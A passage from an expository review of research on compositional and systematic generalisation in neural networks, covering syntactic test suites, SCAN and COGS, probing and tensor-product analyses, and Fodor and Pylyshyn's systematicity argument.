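A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 test suites of this kind, each typically with 20 to 30 items. One kind uses four versions of a sentence that misleads readers:

- A begins "The child kicked in the chaos found ..."
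- B has "forgotten" in place of "kicked".
- C keeps "kicked" but puts "who was" before it.
- D makes both changes, which gives "who was forgotten".

In A, a reader first takes "kicked" as the main verb, so "found" comes as a surprise. "Forgotten" can't be the main verb, so it removes the ambiguity, as does "who was". A model passes an item only if "found" is less surprising in both B and C than in A, and the difference between C and D is smaller than the difference between A and B. Surprisals of 12, 9, 8 and 7.5 bits for A to D would pass, because C and D differ by only 0.5 bits, while A and B differ by 3.

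The word "found" is the same in all four versions, so its overall frequency can't determine the result. Because a model must satisfy several inequalities at once, guessing scores only about 25% on average. Hu and colleagues designed most of the suites so that a model using only short runs of words couldn't beat chance.

Among several kinds of model trained on 1 to 42 million words of newspaper text, architecture affected the scores more than the amount of text did. One model that learned from syntactic trees matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as much text. Models that predicted ordinary text better did not reliably score higher on the suites.

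Minimal pairs suit pretrained models because the models don't have to learn an artificial notation. Unlike SCAN and COGS, minimal-pair suites don't withhold any construction from training, so a good score shows that a model has learned a grammatical distinction, but not that it has extended a word or phrase to a role absent from its training data. The method also requires word probabilities, which companies often don't release for their strongest models.

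### A high score with unknown exposure

Ordinary web text contains no COGS formulas, so unless the benchmark leaked, T5 still had to connect "hedgehog" as an object with the right formula to earn its original COGS scores. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky accept that this ability is worth testing but regard it as a different question. The original test was meant to measure whether a learner that understands "X saw Y" can also understand "Y saw X" without any direct evidence about the second, and pretraining text provides such evidence. Their distinction seems right. A high score shows that a model can apply its knowledge of English to a new notation, which is a real form of generalisation but a weaker one than the test was meant to detect.

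When a model's training data is unknown, its failures are easier to interpret than its successes. LLaMA scored 28.9% on modified subjects in SLOG although it must have read many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so a lack of evidence about English can't explain the low score. However, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts found that pretrained models have no trouble with modified subjects, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model and the testing method.

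There seem to be no published scores on SCAN, COGS, CFQ or SLOG for the leading models of late 2026. Even Wei's 2026 SLOG comparison uses T5 and LLaMA scores from 2023. It is therefore unknown whether these models would pass the tests, and the older scores can't be used to predict it.

### Designs that restore control

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, came closer to testing a recent model under controlled conditions. They generated pairs of artificial languages with entirely new vocabularies and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and several smaller models to translate between them. The prompt contained a grammar made of paired rules. For example, a verb phrase might be a verb followed by a noun phrase in the first language, and a noun phrase followed by a verb in the second.

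GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000, and less sharply as sentences grew longer. Changing the basic word order of the target language made almost no difference. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing a word or leaving one untranslated. GPT-5 therefore seems to have more trouble finding the right entry in a long list than putting words together. Because the prompt states every rule, the experiment tests whether a model can apply a grammar, not whether it can infer one from examples, as SCAN and COGS require.

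Using new words also leaves the sentence structure familiar. A model trained on English text has learned that nouns with prepositional phrases can be subjects, whatever the nouns are. Its training data may also include descriptions of MiniSCAN, which could lead it to interpret an unknown word as "three times". Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further by giving models descriptions of fictional languages that combine features rare or unknown in real ones, with no example outputs. Some models occasionally produced exactly the right translation, though results varied widely between models and tasks.

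A good test should also check that a model doesn't generalise too far. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words to test when models accept new combinations and when they avoid them. Speakers avoid some patterns that they could have expected to hear but never have. The paper reports that models accept new combinations but don't show this avoidance. A suite in which every withheld sentence is grammatical, like the dog split, would miss this failure.

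If researchers know the training data, they can sort test items by what the model has seen. Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this for CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. They built test sets in which the model had seen all, some or none of the relevant pairings, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of unseen pairings rose. For existing benchmarks, they used overlap with a known collection of captioned images as a substitute for the full training data.

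The same approach would work for language models trained on text that anyone can search. Researchers could even remove every example of a structure, such as the modified subject, before pretraining. They would have to train a new model for each structure, which is affordable at the scale of Hu and colleagues' newspaper text but not at the scale of the leading models.

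## Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

A good score is more informative when we know exactly what a network was trained on, but it still measures only the network's outputs. Two networks can give the same answers in different ways, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about what happens inside. Some researchers have therefore started to look for structured representations in the networks.

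### Behaviour and competence

In *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (2024), McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues asked researchers in the field to rate a definition of compositional behaviour as a model's tendency to give the correct output for an input, provided that it gives the correct outputs for the parts of that input, where people decide what counts as a part. For example, a model that can correctly say who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born behaves compositionally if it can also give the birth year of the author of *1984*. Respondents broadly accepted the definition, agreed that the models of the time fell short of it, and doubted that making models larger would be enough. They were split on what to do instead.

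The definition doesn't take training data into account. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* objects that this makes systematicity impossible to judge, because a model that had memorised the combined answer would count as compositional. The objection holds for Hadley's levels of systematicity, which depend on where each word appeared in training. The definition is still useful for pretrained models whose training data outsiders can't inspect, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of generalisation.

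The same paper distinguishes systematic behaviour from representational systematicity. The latter is a competence: the network's internal representations are built from reusable parts, and its operations respond to how those parts are arranged. Such a competence normally leads to systematic behaviour, but noise or limited computing power can hide it. The paper grades existing tests by the level of systematicity they require:

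| Test | Level required |
|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | Probably weak |
| SCAN, longer outputs | At least quasi |
| SCAN, "jump" | Strong, but without embedded clauses |
| Hupkes and colleagues' systematicity test | Probably weak |
| Hupkes and colleagues' productivity test | At least quasi |
| COGS and SLOG | Strong |

The grade for COGS seems too high for its deeper nested clauses, because every word in them can keep a position it had in training. At every level, these tests measure behaviour, and inferring representations from behaviour can go wrong. A model may behave systematically without systematic representations, or have systematic representations and still fail the tests.

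Animals can succeed at a task without the competence it is meant to test. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as evidence that animals understand sameness, until later experiments showed that some were responding to how varied the items were. Failure can also mislead researchers, because one component of a network may represent the structure while a later component fails to use it. Yao and Koller proposed this explanation for BART's failures on COGS.

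### Decoding the parts

Researchers often look for parts with a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property of the input from a network's internal state. A successful probe is weak evidence of structure, as the language with only four sentences shows. Here are two ways to encode it:

| Sentence | List code | Slot code |
|---|---|---|
| *aRa* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| *aRb* | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
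| *bRa* | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| *bRb* | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The list code has one unit for each sentence. The slot code has units for "*a* first", "*b* first", "*a* second" and "*b* second". A probe can decode whether the second term is *a* from either code, by reading the third number in the slot code or adding the first and third numbers in the list code.

The codes differ when the probe's own training leaves out *bRa*. Writing *v* for the code of a sentence, the slot code satisfies

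$$v(aRa)-v(aRb)+v(bRb)=v(bRa).$$

A linear probe that gives 1 for *aRa* and 0 for both *aRb* and *bRb* must therefore give 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 for *bRa*, which is correct. In the list code, the left-hand side is (1, −1, 0, 1), and the other three sentences contain no information about the unit for *bRa*. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about images: features can often be decoded even when they don't support generalisation to new combinations, but if the features are additive, seeing two combinations for each feature value can be enough to generalise.

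*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a stricter test than an ordinary probe, based on Smolensky's tensor products. In one experiment, ten recurrent sequence-to-sequence networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. The test then had three steps:

1. The experimenters chose a set of roles, such as each letter's position counted from both ends of the list.
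2. They fitted a formula to the encoder's vectors: a tensor-product representation of the list, followed by one fixed linear transformation.
3. They gave the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's, and checked whether it still produced the right list.

The decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every network when positions were counted from both ends. A formula that ignored order did badly. The experimenters repeated the test with three tasks and four architectures, training ten networks for each combination. Average accuracy with the same roles was 97.3% for one combination and above 99% for the other eleven. When networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order, the formula that ignored order also worked well.

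The method also works on large language models. After a model processes "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", editing its internal state can move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaves as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another experiment, the formula worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though it was fitted without any such sentences. A list code would fail this test, as it did with *bRa*.

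These results are good evidence that the networks represent fillers and roles separately, and that these representations affect what the networks do. They are weaker evidence of systematic learning. The letter networks were tested on a random split, so they had almost certainly seen every letter in every position. Although "scientist" as a subject was new to the formula, the language models had probably read many sentences about scientists.

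### Measures that predict failure

If structured representations help networks generalise, a measure of structure should predict which networks succeed. An and Du (2026) propose such a measure in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, based on the idea that meaning is a homomorphism. They train a small auxiliary model to predict a network's vector for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the vectors of its parts. The homomorphism error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors, so a low error should mean the network composes its representations consistently.

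An and Du trained small Transformers on commands similar to SCAN's, with up to 15 meaningless words inserted at random. As they added more, the error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding a penalty for homomorphism error during training raised accuracy (*p* = 0.023).

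The 73% is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy varied by only about five points and the inserted words could have affected both measures independently. Also, the test commands had 5 to 12 verbs, while the training commands in this experiment had at most two, so the test measured generalisation to longer commands more than to new combinations.

A more serious problem is how An and Du define the vector for a phrase. If **h**<sub>jump</sub> and **h**<sub>twice</sub> are the vectors for the two words, the target is

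$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{jump twice}}=\tfrac12\left(\mathbf{h}_{\text{jump}}+\mathbf{h}_{\text{twice}}\right).$$

An auxiliary model that receives both word vectors could predict this target perfectly by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. The remaining error may then reflect how well the auxiliary model was fitted more than it reflects the network's structure. The penalty could still have improved accuracy in another way, such as by keeping the vectors small.

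In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations a given network will get wrong. They note that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so some features must point in similar directions. Suppose the vector for "jump" is (1, 0) and the vector for "twice" is (0.8, 0.6). If a later layer detects "jump" by reading the first number, it gets 0.8 even when only "twice" is present. An ideal decoder could still separate the two, but noise makes this harder when the directions are close.

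Their measure of overlap uses the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 0 at right angles and 0.8 in this example. They add up each vector's absolute cosines with all the others in the combination, then divide the largest total by the number of vectors. "Jump twice" would score 0.8/2 = 0.4. The calculation uses the vectors of the separate concepts, so the network doesn't have to process the combination first.

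Lu and colleagues trained Transformers of several sizes on between 4% and 80% of the SCAN commands. Each network was less accurate on commands with more overlap, unless it got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. They also gave Llama-3.2-3B two-step questions like the one about *1984*'s author, using only those where the model could answer both steps separately. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855.

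This is better evidence than the homomorphism error because it predicts differences between combinations within a single network. But the correlation is between groups of questions, so individual questions are probably much harder to predict. The SCAN experiment also used random subsets of commands, so it didn't deliberately keep any word out of a particular position.

The result counts against full systematicity. A system that applied the same rule to every symbol would do equally well whichever symbols it had to combine. If accuracy depends on the angle between two word vectors, the network uses its parts but does not treat them all alike. The accuracy of the MLC network similarly depended on the colour of a disc.

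### Parts that a network doesn't use

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied the relation between parts and behaviour using artificial tasks. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set, and a module is a matrix of weights, **Θ**<sub>k</sub>. The correct output for an input *x* is

$$f(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\Theta_k x\Big),$$

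where *z<sub>k</sub>* states how strongly the task uses module *k*, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **Ω** is a matrix shared by all tasks. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, even before their strengths vary. An ordinary feedforward network received *x* and a description of the task, and had to produce the output for combinations of modules that it had not seen in training.

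The networks generalised well when they were large enough and trained on enough tasks. This is evidence against the survey respondents' doubts about scale, though only for artificial tasks with suitable training data. The table shows how well a linear probe could recover the modules from the task description and from the network's third layer, and how well the network did on new tasks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

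| Task description | Modules decoded from description | Modules decoded from network | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The list, scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, the network made the modules easier to decode than they were in the description. Across networks of different sizes, those with more decodable modules generalised better. The most informative failures occurred when the description was just the list of strengths. The modules were then perfectly decodable from the input, but networks that didn't generalise lost this information in their deeper layers, so providing the modules in the input isn't enough to make a network use them.

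The relation between decoding and success is partly a matter of logic. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a model handles nearly all tasks correctly, and no two tasks have nearly the same outputs, then some decoder can recover the modules. Roughly, one could run the model on many inputs and see which task its outputs match. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the decoder is linear, so only the fact that a linear decoder works is a discovery about how these networks work.

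In other experiments, networks represent the parts of a task but fail to generalise. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on tasks that combine hidden variables. They could decode these variables from its activations, but the network failed on tasks outside its training range. It succeeded only when they added a component that took the decoded variables as an explicit input.

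Even an untrained network can have compositional structure if the term is defined loosely enough. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) calls representations compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. It proves that if the inputs have this property, so do the representations in a network with random weights, in the limit of infinite width. The list code for the four sentences also qualifies, since any two different sentences have a similarity of zero. Structure in this sense can't explain systematic behaviour, because a system that only stores sentences can have it.

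### Two readings of the internal evidence

If researchers find parts inside a trained network and show, by editing them, that they control its behaviour, then on one reading, which we can call the mechanism reading, this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation. The network can handle "Mary loves John" because it uses the same parts and operations as for "John loves Mary". Symbolic theories offer this kind of explanation, and the experiment with "clever" goes some way towards providing it. Showing that the parts control behaviour also answers Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that the parts of a tensor product can't have effects.

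On the necessity reading, the same evidence shows only that this network turned out to be systematic, when the challenge was to explain why any network must be. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Fodor and McLaughlin called connectionist theory "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks. In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), for example, whether a standard recurrent network reached a compositional solution depended on seemingly minor random factors, such as the order in which it encountered the tasks.

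The two readings give different verdicts on a network that gives all the right answers by an unexpected route. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. Russin and colleagues use it to show that a speaker with a rule for combining words and a speaker with 100 separate entries can behave identically. A network with 100 entries would pass a test on any split of these sentences if all of them had been in its pretraining data. The mechanism reading correctly classes this network as unsystematic, because changing how it represents a name in one sentence wouldn't affect the other nine sentences containing that name. The network is also unsystematic on the necessity reading, because leaving one sentence out of training would have produced a network with 99 entries.

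Evans also proposed a behavioural test, teaching the speaker a new name in one sentence and checking whether they understand it in others. A speaker who relied on a list would fail. Similarly, the list network can't pass every split if the experimenter trains it from scratch for each one and withholds the test sentences.

Suppose an architecture passes every split under those conditions, but nobody can find reusable parts in the resulting networks. On the mechanism reading, either researchers have overlooked the parts or the behaviour remains unexplained. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* accepts that networks which behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. On the necessity reading, this case is better than a single network with well-understood parts. Each split requires a newly trained network,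 so passing all of them would show that the architecture and training procedure reliably produce systematic networks, at least for this language, but it would not explain why.

Looking inside many networks can help supply that reason. The tests with letter lists covered 120 networks, and the formula that counts positions from both ends worked well for every combination of task and architecture. Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such regularities. In their tasks, the number of units a network needs to combine modules grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination requires exponentially more capacity. If training favours simpler solutions, it should tend to find the compositional one.

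But Redhardt and colleagues haven't proved that training finds this solution, and in their experiments whether it did depended on the data. When groups of modules never appeared together in training, as in the group split, networks generalised poorly. In that case, several sets of modules fit the training data equally well, so no architecture could be guaranteed to find the right one without further assumptions.

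The necessity reading sets a standard closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but symbolic theories don't meet it either without further assumptions to rule out unsystematic grammars like G2.
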